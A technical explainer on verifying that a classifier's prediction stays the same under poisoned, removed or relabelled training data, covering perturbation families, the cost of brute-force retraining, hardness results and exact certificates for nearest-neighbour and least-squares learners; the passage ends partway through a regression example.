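# Verifying that a model's prediction is stable under training-data changes without retraining every possible model

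## What it means for a prediction to be stable

In supervised machine learning, a computer program learns to classify new cases from examples with recorded correct answers. A bank, for instance, might hold ten thousand old loan applications. Each has a row of numbers, called features (income, debts, years in the current job), and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". Together the applications form the training set, and a single application with its label is a training point. The learner is the whole procedure that turns a training set into a classifier, which is called the model. A new application for which the bank wants a prediction is a test input.

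A prediction is stable if the learner would have given the same answer after training on any dataset in a stated collection of alternatives. A bank's training data, for example, could easily have been slightly different if a clerk had mistyped a label, a customer had asked the bank to erase a record, or a fraudster had added a few invented applications. If the bank trains again on the altered data, most applicants will get the same prediction as before, but some will get the opposite one. Verifying stability means proving that the prediction for one test input is the same across the whole collection, which is nearly always too large for anyone to train a model on every dataset in it.

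Write T for the training set, L for the learner, L(T) for the resulting model and L(T)(x) for that model's prediction on the test input x. Write Δ(T) for the perturbation family, the set of all datasets that the claim has to cover. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, define x as stable (their word is "robust") if

L(T')(x) = L(T)(x) for every T' in Δ(T).

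One toy example has 13 training points, each a single number labeled white or black. The learner builds a decision tree with one dividing line, which it places at 10. Seven white points and two black points lie at or below the line, and the four points above it are all black. The tree therefore labels a new point at 5 white, the majority label on its side. If up to two training points are removed, 10 remains a best place for the line. In the worst case, both removed points are white, which leaves five white and two black points at or below the line. White is still the majority, so we can conclude that the prediction at 5 is stable under up to two removals without training the 92 possible trees.

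When a model predicts a number instead of a class, requiring identical predictions is too strict. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, count such a prediction as stable if training on any of the alternative datasets would give a prediction within a tolerance ε of the original.

### Who asks the question

Much of the literature is about data poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately alters training data to change what the trained model does. This is possible wherever an organisation gathers data from crowdworkers or public repositories. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, give the example of a loan applicant who corrupts training labels so that the model approves their own loan. They also suggest that a person refused by a model could look for the smallest set of training labels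 on which the refusal depends, and contest the decision if any of those labels is wrong.

Training data can be unreliable even without an attacker. Meyer and colleagues consider labels that are noisy or carry social bias. In their example, a company predicts salaries from past pay records in which women may have been underpaid by up to $10,000 each. Depending on how the company corrects the records, the predicted salary for one new employee can fall anywhere between $68,000 and $83,000.

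*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's data protection law, GDPR, includes a "right to be forgotten", so a company may have to delete people's records from its training data. If a prediction is stable under the removal of up to n records, the company can delete any n of them and retrain without changing that prediction. Stability does not show that the existing model has forgotten anyone. The paper also applies its bounds to differential privacy, a framework that limits how much a system's output may depend on any one person's record.

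### Four families of altered datasets

A claim that a prediction is stable means little unless it specifies the family of training-data changes it covers. Four families are common, each with a budget n, the largest number of training points that may change.

- Removal of up to n points: Δₙ(T) = {T' ⊆ T : |T ∖ T'| ≤ n}, where T ∖ T' is the set of points in T that are missing from T'.
- Insertion or replacement. With insertion, T' = T ∪ A, where A holds at most n new points. With replacement, T' = (T ∖ S) ∪ A, where S holds the discarded points and |S| = |A| ≤ n. The new points may be anything the input format allows.
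- Label changes: every point keeps its features, and yᵢ' ≠ yᵢ for at most n of the labels.
- Bounded changes to features: at most n points move, and each moves only a short way, ‖xᵢ' − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε. The budget here has two parts, how many points move and how far.

Removing points from T can model poisoning, even though attackers usually add data, because the bank holds T after the attack. Suppose a fraudster has inserted up to n applications. The clean training set is T without those applications, so it is a member of Δₙ(T). The bank doesn't know which member it is, but if all of them lead to the same prediction on x, the clean one does too, and the fraudster's additions did not change the prediction on x. Drews and colleagues use the removal family for this reason. A bank needs the insertion family instead if it trusts its present data but fears future insertions, or if it suspects an attacker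 has already deleted points.

Papers differ in how they count replacements. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) treats a training set as a multiset, in which the same point may occur more than once, and measures the distance between D and D' as |(D ∖ D') ∪ (D' ∖ D)|, the number of points in one but not the other. Replacing a point counts as two changes, because the old point is only in D and the new one is only in D'. A guarantee up to distance 10 therefore covers ten removals but only five replacements or five label changes, since changing a label amounts to replacing the point. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021), an add-or-remove budget of b permits b removals and b additions together, and replacement is essentially as powerful as adding and removing points, except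 that it preserves the size of the training set.

Budgets for different families of changes are also hard to compare because limiting what an attacker can change may allow a different training method. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) reports that, on one image-classification task, at least half of the test images are provably stable under 176 label changes, or under 20 insertions and deletions. If an attacker can change only labels, the images themselves remain trustworthy, and a variant of the method can take advantage of this by also learning from unlabelled images.

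### Stable, correct and accurate

A stable prediction can be wrong. A learner that ignores its data and always predicts "repaid" makes perfectly stable but worthless predictions. Gao and colleagues require a claim of stability to hold whether or not the prediction is correct, because a learner usually cannot tell which of its predictions are correct. Instability doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong either, since some predictions must depend on the training data for the data to be worth collecting.

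Stability is also a property of a single test input, unlike average accuracy. When Meyer and colleagues allowed 1% of training labels to be wrong in a task that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, the linear model's prediction could flip for 49.3% of the test inputs. Each unstable input has its own worst set of label changes, and a single altered dataset may not flip them all, so this figure doesn't show that accuracy could fall by 49 points. But if 70% of test inputs are both correctly classified and provably stable at budget n, no dataset in the family can push accuracy on that test set below 70%.

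Changes to the test input are a separate subject. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to fool a fixed model, whereas in the definition above x stays fixed and the model varies. Backdoor attacks combine the two. The attacker plants training points that teach the model to react to a pattern, called the trigger, and later adds the trigger to a test input. A proof of stability can still help if it applies to the input with the trigger already added, because it then guarantees the same prediction that clean training data would have produced. That prediction may still be wrong, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) assumes that the trigger fails against a model trained on clean data. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) analyses changes to the training data and the test input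 jointly.

### Certificates and flipping sets

A certificate is a proof that one prediction is stable up to a stated budget. The certified radius of a prediction is the largest budget for which a method can provide such a proof. Certified accuracy at budget n is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least n.

A method is sound if it never calls an unstable prediction stable, and complete if it proves every stable prediction stable. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a method that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Most practical methods are sound but incomplete because they work with an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. In the 13-point example, the simplest interval calculation gives a lower bound of 5/9 on the white share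 below the line, although the true minimum is 5/7. It divides the smallest possible number of white points (five) by the largest possible number of points (nine), but no dataset in the family has both. The bound is still above one half, so it proves that white wins. In a closer case, a bound this loose could fall below one half even if white always wins, so an incomplete method's failure to certify a prediction does not show that the prediction is unstable.

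Evidence of instability comes from a flipping set, a set of training points whose removal or relabelling changes the prediction. Let s be the size of the smallest one. A certificate at budget k rules out every flipping set of size k or less, so s is at least k + 1. Anyone who finds a flipping set of size m has shown that s is at most m. Together,

k + 1 ≤ s ≤ m,

and when the two ends meet, s is known exactly. Some authors report s and others s − 1, the largest harmless budget, so figures from different papers can be off by one. With more than two classes there is also a separate minimum for each rival class, and s is the smallest of these. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) computes the minimum number of label changes class by class.

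The two bounds can come from unrelated methods or from one computation. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) fix the budget and ask how much damage an attacker can do within it. Any altered dataset their solver finds is a working attack, so the damage it causes is a lower limit on the worst possible damage. The solver also updates an upper limit on that damage as it runs.

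In practice the gap is often wide. Gupta and colleagues computed lower and upper bounds on the fewest label changes that would give a test point the opposite class under a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. They then retrained on the altered labels to see whether the prediction really flipped. Four of their fifteen datasets show the range (the bounds are averages over test points):

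| Dataset | Training points | Lower bound | Upper bound | Flipped on retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (4 or 0) | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.79 | 17% |
| Letters (D or O) | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.16 | 55% |
| Emo (text, BERT features) | 11,678 | 560.45 | 2,153.26 | 97% |
| Census Income | 80,136 | 87.19 | 2,542.06 | 33% |

The last column is low in places because of how Gupta and colleagues define a flip. They treat the learner as unknown and count the label changes needed for some linear classifier to fit all the new labels and give the test point the opposite class. A particular learner may well produce a different classifier, so their upper bound applies to that learner only once retraining has confirmed the flip. Their lower bound is not a certificate for it either, because a learner that tolerates a few training errors could flip after fewer changes.

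### Random seeds and data order

Least-squares regression gives the same model every time it runs on the same data, but neural network training generally does not, because it starts from random parameter values and processes the training points in small batches in random order. Two runs on the same training set can make different predictions for x, so L(T)(x) has no single value for L(T')(x) to equal.

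One remedy is to fix the random seed, the number from which the computer generates all its random choices, and treat it as part of the learner. The mixed-integer certificates of Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues hold for one seed, and each altered point keeps the original's place in its batch. *Abstract Gradient Training* also fixes the hyperparameters, which are settings such as learning rate and batch size that people choose before training. Meyer and colleagues instead count the choice of hyperparameters as part of the learner, so changing the dataset may also change the settings. A certificate for a fixed seed is exact, but it covers only that seed, so the bank needs a new certificate if it retrains with a different seed.

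The other remedy is to average over seeds. Gao and colleagues define a weaker attacker who must choose the altered dataset before the learner draws its randomness r. The quantity to bound is the maximum, over all T' in the family, of the probability over r that L_r(T')(x) ≠ y, where y is the label that the prediction should keep. This makes a flip improbable rather than impossible, which is much easier to achieve. For example, if a learner trains on 100 points drawn at random from 10,000, an attacker who replaces one point without knowing the draw has a 1% chance of getting it into the sample. An attacker who knows the seed can replace one of the 100 points that the learner will use.

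## Why retraining on every dataset is infeasible

The most direct way to verify that a prediction is stable is to train a model on every dataset in the perturbation family and compare the models' predictions. This brute-force method is sound and complete if the learner is deterministic and the family is finite, but it is infeasible because it requires training far too many models.

### Counting the datasets

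Take the removal family with budget n for a training set of N distinct points. There are C(N, i) = N!/(i!(N − i)!) ways to choose i points to remove, and i can be anything from 0 (the unchanged dataset) to n. The size of the family is therefore

|Δₙ(T)| = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n).

For the 13-point example with two removals, this gives 1 + 13 + 78 = 92 models, which a laptop can train in a moment. For 1,000 points and ten removals, it gives about 2.7 × 10²³. A computer that trained a million models per second would need more than eight billion years. Nearly all of the total comes from the last term, which grows by a factor of (N − n + 1)/n when the number of removals rises from n − 1 to n. Here, going from nine removals to ten multiplies it by about 99.

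Drews and colleagues, whose tool Antidote verifies decision trees, give counts for a larger dataset. It consists of the 13,007 training images of ones and sevens in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

| Training points | Removals allowed | Share of the data | Datasets in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 | 15% | 92 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | about 10²³ |
| 13,007 | 50 | 0.4% | about 10¹⁴¹ |
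| 13,007 | 64 | 0.5% | about 10¹⁷⁴ |
| 13,007 | 192 | 1.5% | about 10⁴³² |

Label changes produce at least as many possible datasets as removals. With two classes, each choice of points to relabel gives exactly one new dataset, so the count is the same. With ten classes, each changed label has nine alternatives, so there are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as many datasets with exactly ten changed labels as with exactly ten removals.

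If new points can enter the data, the number of possible datasets may be infinite. For example, if one loan application is replaced and income can be any real number, each possible income gives a different dataset. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) makes this point about missing records, which could have held any values. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number is finite in practice, but ten 32-bit features still allow 2³²⁰, or about 10⁹⁶, versions of one new point. Retraining on a grid of values doesn't prove stability, because the prediction could flip between two grid points.

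### Leaving out one point at a time

A test that needs less computation is to remove each training point in turn, retrain, and see whether the prediction changes. Statisticians call this *leave-one-out* retraining, and the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces it to work by Cook and Weisberg in 1982. For N training points it takes N + 1 trainings, including one on the full dataset, which is already a lot for a large model. At one hour per training, 50,000 points would take almost six years on one machine. But for a deterministic learner, it does verify whether the prediction is stable when any one point is removed, because it tests every such removal.

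Leave-one-out retraining, which removes one training point at a time, can't verify that a prediction is stable when two points are removed. Suppose a bank assesses loan applicants with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test input the label of the closest training point. The two training points closest to a new applicant are identical applications labelled "repaid", and the next closest is labelled "defaulted". Leave-one-out retraining finds no influential point, because whichever point is removed, at least one of the duplicates remains and the prediction is still "repaid". Removing both duplicates changes the prediction to "defaulted".

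A whole dataset can look irrelevant in this way. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) analyses an idealised case in which the training data fall into groups of interchangeable points and the learner needs only one point from each group. If every group has at least two points, each point's leave-one-out value is exactly zero, yet deleting an entire group raises the model's error. Real data only approximate these assumptions, and the error is an average over many inputs, but the mechanism is the same as with the two loan applications.

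Something similar happens with real images. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 20 poisoned training points. Leaving out one poisoned point often had nearly as little effect as leaving out a correct one, presumably because the other 19 were still in the training set.

One might hope to repair the method by adding up the single-point effects. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, show that this fails even in linear regression, where a formula gives each effect exactly. Suppose the data contain c identical copies of a point, each with leverage h, a measure of how strongly the fitted value at a point depends on that point's own label. Removing all c copies changes the prediction by

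c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times as much as removing one copy. This ratio is always greater than c. For two copies with h = 0.45 it is 11, and it grows without limit as h approaches one half. Hu and colleagues prove that picking the points with the largest individual effects can therefore miss the most damaging subset.

The effects of removing different points can also cancel. In another of their examples, removing the two points with the largest individual effects moves the prediction less than removing one of them. A prediction that flips when one point is removed may flip back when a second is removed too, so a brute-force check can't be shortened by testing only removals of exactly n points.

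### Retraining on random subsets

Another shortcut is to retrain on some randomly chosen members of the family. If B of the |Δ| datasets change the prediction, and the bank draws M datasets independently and uniformly, the chance of missing all the bad ones is

(1 − B/|Δ|)ᴹ.

With 1,000 points, ten removals and a single bad dataset, a million retrainings have a chance of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of finding it.

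Retraining on randomly chosen datasets can miss an instability even when many datasets flip the prediction. Suppose a training set of 1,000 points contains two duplicates, and the prediction flips whenever both are removed. A random removal of ten points includes both with probability (10/1,000) × (9/999), or about 0.00009, so 1,000 such retrainings still have a 91% chance of missing the problem. If the prediction flips only when five particular points are all removed, even a million retrainings miss it with probability 99.997%.

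Retraining on randomly drawn datasets supports a weaker claim. If the prediction doesn't flip in 1,000 draws, the bank can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the datasets in the family flip it. But 0.3% of this family is 8 × 10²⁰ datasets, and an attacker would deliberately choose one of those. Sampling can give guarantees against an attacker when it is part of the learner, which trains models on random samples and takes a vote among them to make the final prediction.

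### When a huge family is easy

Verification can be easy even when the family of possible training datasets is very large. Suppose a learner ignores all features and predicts the majority label, and its training data has 600 applications labelled "repaid" and 400 labelled "defaulted". The worst an attacker can do is remove "repaid" points. After 199 removals "repaid" still leads by 401 to 400, so the prediction is stable under up to 199 removals. Checking this takes one subtraction, while retraining on every dataset the attacker could produce would require about 10²¹⁵ runs.

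Infinitely many possible datasets can be treated as one case if they all produce the same model. In the 13-point example, the tree may place its dividing line only at whole numbers. Moving a training point from 7.2 to 7.4 doesn't carry it across any possible line, so the learner builds the same tree. The same is true of a move to any other position between 7 and 8.

Some very wide neural networks also have this kind of structure. Their score for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, so a computer can calculate how much each label change moves the score and make the largest changes first. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* uses this to find the smallest set of harmful label changes by sorting, which takes time proportional to N log N for N training labels. An earlier exact method for the same kind of network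 treated the task as a general optimisation problem and could handle only a few hundred training points.

### A problem with no known shortcut

Gupta and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of label changes is NP-complete when the attacker knows only that the model will be a linear classifier. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and an algorithm like that for one would give one for all of them.

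A linear classifier computes f(x) = sign(w·x + b), where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant called the bias. Given N training points with labels +1 or −1, a test input xₜ, a desired class yₜ and a number κ, the decision problem is whether some linear classifier has f(xₜ) = yₜ and disagrees with fewer than κ of the training labels. The attacker would have to change the labels it disagrees with. Checking a proposed classifier takes polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

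To show that it is as hard as anything in NP, Gupta and colleagues translate a known NP-complete problem, vertex cover, into it. A graph is a set of vertices, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. Vertex cover asks whether some set of fewer than κ vertices touches every edge. For a graph with p vertices, the translation builds a dataset with p + 1 features:

- For each vertex i, a training point with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, labelled −1.
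- For each edge between i and j, a training point with a 1 in positions i, j and p + 1, labelled +1.
- A test input with a 1 in position p + 1 only, and desired class −1.

We first take b = 0. The test input gets class −1 only if the last weight is negative. An edge point keeps its label +1 only if wᵢ + wⱼ plus that negative weight is at least zero, so wᵢ or wⱼ must be positive. But a vertex point keeps its label −1 only if its weight is negative. So for every edge whose label stays the same, the attacker has to relabel at least one of its two vertices. Relabelling an edge point takes as many changes as relabelling one of its vertices, so we can assume the attacker relabels only vertices, and these form a vertex cover.

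Conversely, any vertex cover gives a working attack. If the vertices in the cover are relabeled and given weight 3, and everything else is given weight −1, each edge point scores at least 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, as required. Covering all three edges of a triangle, for example, takes two vertices, so flipping the prediction on the test input takes two label changes.

The printed proof has a gap, because it allows b to vary but works only if b = 0. A classifier with weight 1 on every vertex position, weight 0 on the last position and b = −1.5 fits every original label and gives the test input class −1, so the attacker needs no changes. Adding κ copies of the all-zero point, labelled +1, repairs the proof, so the theorem still holds. A classifier with negative b misclassifies all κ copies, which exceeds the budget, and for b ≥ 0 the original reasoning about edges and vertices still works.

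NP-completeness describes the worst case, and here the number of features grows with the graph. With two features, straight lines can divide 1,000 points in about a million ways, and a computer can try them all. The handwritten-digit dataset in Gupta and colleagues' experiments has 16 features and 1,404 training points, which linear classifiers can divide in up to about 10³⁷ ways. The theorem also concerns an attacker who succeeds if any linear classifier fits the altered labels, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for a particular learner whose training rule is known.

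### Bounding the answer from both sides

Computing the exact minimum number of label changes is infeasible for large datasets, so Gupta and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds instead. For the lower bound, they write the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each training label has an unknown that is 1 if the attacker changes the label and 0 if not, and the solver minimises the sum of these unknowns. This is feasible only for small datasets, so they split the training set into disjoint parts, solve each part separately and add up the results. The sum can't exceed the true minimum, because the classifier produced by the best overall attack also works on each part, and no part can need more changes than that attack makes there.

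The drawback is that small parts are easy to fit. With 768 features, a flat boundary can usually fit any labelling of a few hundred points, and then the part adds nothing to the sum. This probably explains the average lower bound of zero on a set of 6,920 film-review sentences, where even 20 parts would hold only 346 points each. It doesn't explain every result, since the Emo text dataset has the same number of features and a high lower bound.

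For the upper bound, the method adds copies of the test input with the desired label, one more than the number of training points, and trains an ordinary linear classifier on the enlarged dataset. If the classifier gives the test input the desired class, the number of original training labels it gets wrong is an upper bound. The method trains ten such classifiers and keeps the smallest count.

Both computations are fast, averaging under four minutes per test input for the lower bound and under two for the upper. On the digits, the method found a "0" that a linear classifier can label "4" after just two training labels are changed. Average upper bounds ranged from about 1% of the training labels on the digits to about 31% on a loan dataset. The lower bounds were much weaker. The average lower bound was above zero on eleven of the fifteen datasets but above one on only four. On Census Income,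 the lower bound was zero for most test inputs, though it exceeded 500 for 5% of them.

Gupta and colleagues also ran IP-Relabel, an earlier method that uses knowledge of the learner to search for label changes that flip its prediction. It returned an answer for every test input on only two of the fifteen datasets, whereas their upper bound always exists. When IP-Relabel succeeded, it often needed far fewer changes. On one version of the film-review data, its sets averaged 67 labels, compared with 1,758 for the upper bound. However, retraining with its changes produced the desired class in only 61% of cases, compared with 99% for the upper bound. The set sizes are not directly comparable because IP-Relabel only needs to flip one learner's prediction, which may leave some altered labels misclassified, while the upper bound counts every label on which the new classifier differs from the original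 data.

### Ways around enumeration

Methods that avoid retraining on the whole family lack some advantage of brute force. Some exploit the structure of a particular learner, as the majority-label example does. These methods can give exact answers, but they don't work for learners without that structure.

Other methods keep an ordinary learner and over-approximate the results that the family of possible datasets could produce. These methods are incomplete, so they can fail to certify a prediction that is stable. With neural networks, the over-approximation often becomes too loose to be useful. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* reports that bounds on a network's parameters can become too loose to certify any prediction after a few training steps, especially with many classes.

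Another option is to change the learner so that its predictions are easier to verify. A bank could split its data into disjoint parts, train a base model on each and let the models vote. One changed label can then change only one vote, so a large lead is safe against a few changes. The simplest proof assumes that a single changed label always flips a base model's vote, which can make the certified radius much smaller than the true one. The certificate covers only the voting ensemble, so the bank has to use the ensemble in place of its original model.

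If proving that a prediction is stable takes too much computation, one can still search for a set of training-data changes that flips it. A failed search doesn't prove stability, because a better search might have found such a set.

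## Nearest neighbours and linear regression: exact answers by counting and sorting

The worst dataset in the perturbation family can be found directly for two common learners, k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) classifiers and least-squares regression. A KNN classifier predicts the most frequent label among the K training points closest to the test input. Least-squares regression predicts a number by fitting a straight line, or a flat surface if there are several features, to the training labels.

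### Removing neighbours

With two classes, A and B, and an odd K fixed in advance, the classifier sorts the training points by their distance from the test input x and takes a majority vote among the first K. If an attacker removes i points, the new neighbours all come from the original K + i closest points. When the prediction is A, the worst removal deletes the closest points labelled A, since removing a B can never help B. Each deletion takes away a vote for A and brings in the next closest point, which may be a B.

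Suppose K = 5 and the eight closest points have the labels A A A A B B A B, in order of distance.

| Points labelled A removed | Five closest points left | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A A A A B | A wins 4–1 |
| 1 | A A A B B | A wins 3–2 |
| 2 | A A B B A | A wins 3–2 |
| 3 | A B B A B | B wins 3–2 |

Removing any two points leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing three can flip it. B needs three of the five places, and the third B is in position 8 in the list, so 8 − 5 = 3 points ahead of it must be removed. In general, if the B that would complete a majority is in position r, the smallest flipping set has r − K points, because removing fewer doesn't bring enough Bs into the nearest K. For the duplicate loan applications in the previous section, K = 1 and r = 3, so flipping the prediction takes two removals.

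This calculation is sound and complete, and it requires computing N distances and sorting them once. With more than two classes, deleting points with the predicted label is still the worst removal, but any other label may overtake the predicted one, so the calculation must compare the predicted label's count with every other label's.

If the attacker can only insert points, the best move is to put Bs right next to x, where each one pushes out the most distant of the five neighbours. The first inserted B pushes out another B and leaves the vote unchanged, so a flip again takes three insertions. If the attacker can replace points, two replacements are enough, because each one deletes an A and inserts a B.

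### A certificate for any mix of changes

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove a simple bound that covers insertions, removals and modifications together. Each changed training point alters at most one neighbour. At worst it moves one vote from the winning label a to the runner-up b, which shrinks the lead by two. If the labels have s_a and s_b votes, the prediction is stable under up to

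⌈(s_a − s_b + t)/2⌉ − 1

changes, where the brackets mean rounding up, and t is 1 if a wins ties against b and 0 if it loses them. In the example above, the lead is 4 − 1 = 3 and the certified radius is 1. That is exact for replacements. For removals alone it is one too low, because the formula assumes that a B takes the place of every deleted A, whereas the second removal actually brings in the A from position 7.

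The proof also needs a fixed rule for ordering training points that are equally distant from x. Software usually picks among them at random, which could change the prediction even on unchanged data. Jia and colleagues instead rank these points by a hash, a number computed from each point's own features and label, so that altering one point doesn't change the order of the others.

They also study radius nearest neighbours, a variant that counts every training point within a fixed distance of x. For this learner they can certify several test inputs jointly. Suppose it correctly labels one input A and another B, each with a lead of five votes, and an attacker may replace three training points. The three insertions can cut each lead by at most three, to two. To flip both predictions, the attacker would also have to delete at least two A votes near the first input and two B votes near the second,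 but only three deletions are allowed. So at least one prediction stays correct, and the certified accuracy on this pair is 1/2, whereas separate certificates would give zero. The argument fails for KNN because an inserted point also pushes out an old neighbour.

In tests on MNIST, Jia and colleagues let the attacker alter 1,000 training images in any way. The certified accuracy of radius neighbours was 22.9% higher than that of bagging, an ensemble whose base models train on random samples, and 40.8% higher than that of Deep Partition Aggregation, whose base models train on disjoint parts of the data. They tuned all the methods to similar accuracy on unaltered data. One reason for the difference is that a modified training point corrupts only one vote in radius neighbours, but up to two in Deep Partition Aggregation and possibly many in bagging.

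Jia and colleagues needed a very large number of voters for these results, and set K to 5,000 for KNN. The lead can't exceed K, so the certified radius is always below about K/2. A larger K allows larger certificates but lowers accuracy, because points less similar to x also vote. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, certified accuracy rose by 43.0% when KNN measured distances between better features. These features came from CLIP, a network that others had trained on 400 million image-text pairs, so the certificate assumes that nobody had poisoned CLIP's training data.

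Counting is easy because it concerns one prediction at a time. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2023), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, consider an attacker who wants to change as many predictions as possible. With K = 1, an inserted point can change the prediction on a test input only if it is closer to that input than the current nearest neighbour, and so inside a ball around the input. The best position for the new point is where the most balls overlap. They prove that finding this position is NP-hard, even if the attacker inserts only one point. Their proof encodes a graph using one feature per vertex, so it doesn't rule out fast methods for data with few features.

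### When the data choose K

In practice, K often depends on the training data too, because software usually chooses it by cross-validation. The software divides the training set into several groups, predicts the labels in each group from the other groups, and keeps the K with the lowest average error. A training point far from x can then affect the prediction on x by changing K.

The counting rule can overstate stability when K is chosen by cross-validation. Suppose the nine points closest to x have the labels A A A A B B B B B, in order of distance. With K = 3 the prediction is A. The second B is in position 6, so the rule gives a smallest flipping set of 6 − 3 = 3, which implies that the prediction is stable under two removals. Now suppose K = 3 was chosen because it made 40 errors in cross-validation and K = 9 made 41. An attacker could remove two points far from x that K = 9 gets wrong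 and K = 3 gets right. If nothing else changes, K = 9 now has the fewest errors, 39 against 40, and the prediction flips to B by 5 votes to 4.

The certificates of Jia and colleagues are valid for a fixed K but would be unsound for a learner that tunes K. In *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Li, Wang and Wang (2022) handle tuning by over-approximation, so their method can prove that a prediction is stable but not that it is unstable. For each candidate K, they bound the cross-validation error that could result from removing up to n points. They keep every K that could have the lowest error under these bounds, and certify the prediction if all of them give the same label whichever points are removed.

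Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, added a search for flipping sets. The program starts with a quick check that skips cross-validation and instead considers every candidate K that cross-validation might select. For each K, it takes the K + n closest points, deletes n with the predicted label and checks whether this label is still the most frequent. If all candidates pass and predict the same label, the prediction is stable. The check typically takes less than a second.

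If the quick check fails, the program looks for an actual flipping set:

1. For each candidate K, it finds the smallest number m of nearby removals that could change the label. If i removals are enough, any larger number is too, because the attacker can spend the extra ones on points just beyond the neighbourhood. The program can therefore use binary search, which takes about 8 checks instead of 180 when n = 180.
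2. It discards every removal set that contains fewer than m of the K + n closest points, since such a set can't flip the prediction at that K.
3. It tests the remaining sets one by one, choosing K anew each time, until one flips the prediction or time runs out.

Choosing K on MNIST can take 30 minutes, so the program doesn't repeat the whole cross-validation for each set. It stores the errors from the full dataset and reclassifies only points that have lost a neighbour and whose label might change as a result.

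On the small Iris dataset of flower measurements, with two removals, brute force took an average of 3,086 seconds per test input. The new method took 5 seconds and gave the same results: 14 predictions were stable and one was unstable. On the Digits dataset, with one removal, brute force failed to decide 179 of 180 test inputs within two hours each, while the new method decided all 180 in an average of 3 seconds.

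Li and colleagues then added up to n randomly altered copies of existing points to the training set of each of six datasets, and allowed larger budgets. The time is the average per test input.

| Dataset | Training points | Removals | Proved stable, 2022 method | Proved stable, 2023 method | Proved unstable, 2023 method | Time, 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 135 | 3 | 73.3% | 86.6% | 6.7% | 120 s |
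| Digits | 1,617 | 16 | 80.6% | 80.0% | 19.0% | 19 s |
| HAR (human activity) | 9,784 | 97 | 71.7% | 71.8% | 26.8% | 21 s |
| Letter | 18,999 | 190 | 5.5% | 5.6% | 94.4% | 4 s |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 180 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 23.0% | 47 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 150 | 36.0% | 36.0% | 64.0% | 558 s |

Except on Iris, the 2023 method proved hardly any more predictions stable than the 2022 method. Its advantage was finding flipping sets for nearly all the others. The 2022 method's over-approximation was therefore already tight on these datasets, and most of the predictions it couldn't certify were unstable.

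On MNIST with 180 removals, all the stability proofs came from the quick check. The slower search found only flipping sets, presumably because even the narrowed space contains far too many removal sets to test. Letter probably has so many unstable predictions because its 26 classes have only about 730 training points each, so removing 190 points can eliminate most of the relevant ones near a test input.

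With the same budgets, the formula of Jia and colleagues certified no predictions on the first four datasets, 61.9% on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. The formula can certify a prediction against 190 changes only if the winning label leads by at least 380 votes, which is impossible when K is less than 380.

### Label weights in linear regression

Least squares has a similar shortcut if only the labels are uncertain. Let X be a table with one row of features per training point, including a constant 1 so that the line needn't pass through zero, and let y be the column of labels. The learner chooses the coefficients θ that minimise the sum of squared errors, and there is a formula for them:

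θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The prediction for a test input x is xᵀθ. Substituting the formula gives

ŷ = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + z_N y_N,

where z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. The prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the features. If label i changes by δᵢ, the prediction moves by zᵢδᵢ, whatever happens to the other labels. So if at most k labels can change, each by at most d in either direction, the largest possible shift is

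d × (the sum of the k largest absolute weights).

The attacker reaches the bound by raising labels that have positive weights and lowering those that have negative weights. Meyer and colleagues prove that this calculation is sound and that some permitted dataset reaches the bound exactly.

For example, suppose a company predicts pay from years of experience and has five records.

| Years of experience | Pay | Weight for a test input with 6 years |
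|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | −0.4 |
| 2 | $54,000 | −0.1 |
| 3 | $61,000 | 0.2 |
| 4 | $64,000 | 0.5 |
| 5 | $71,000 | 0.8 |

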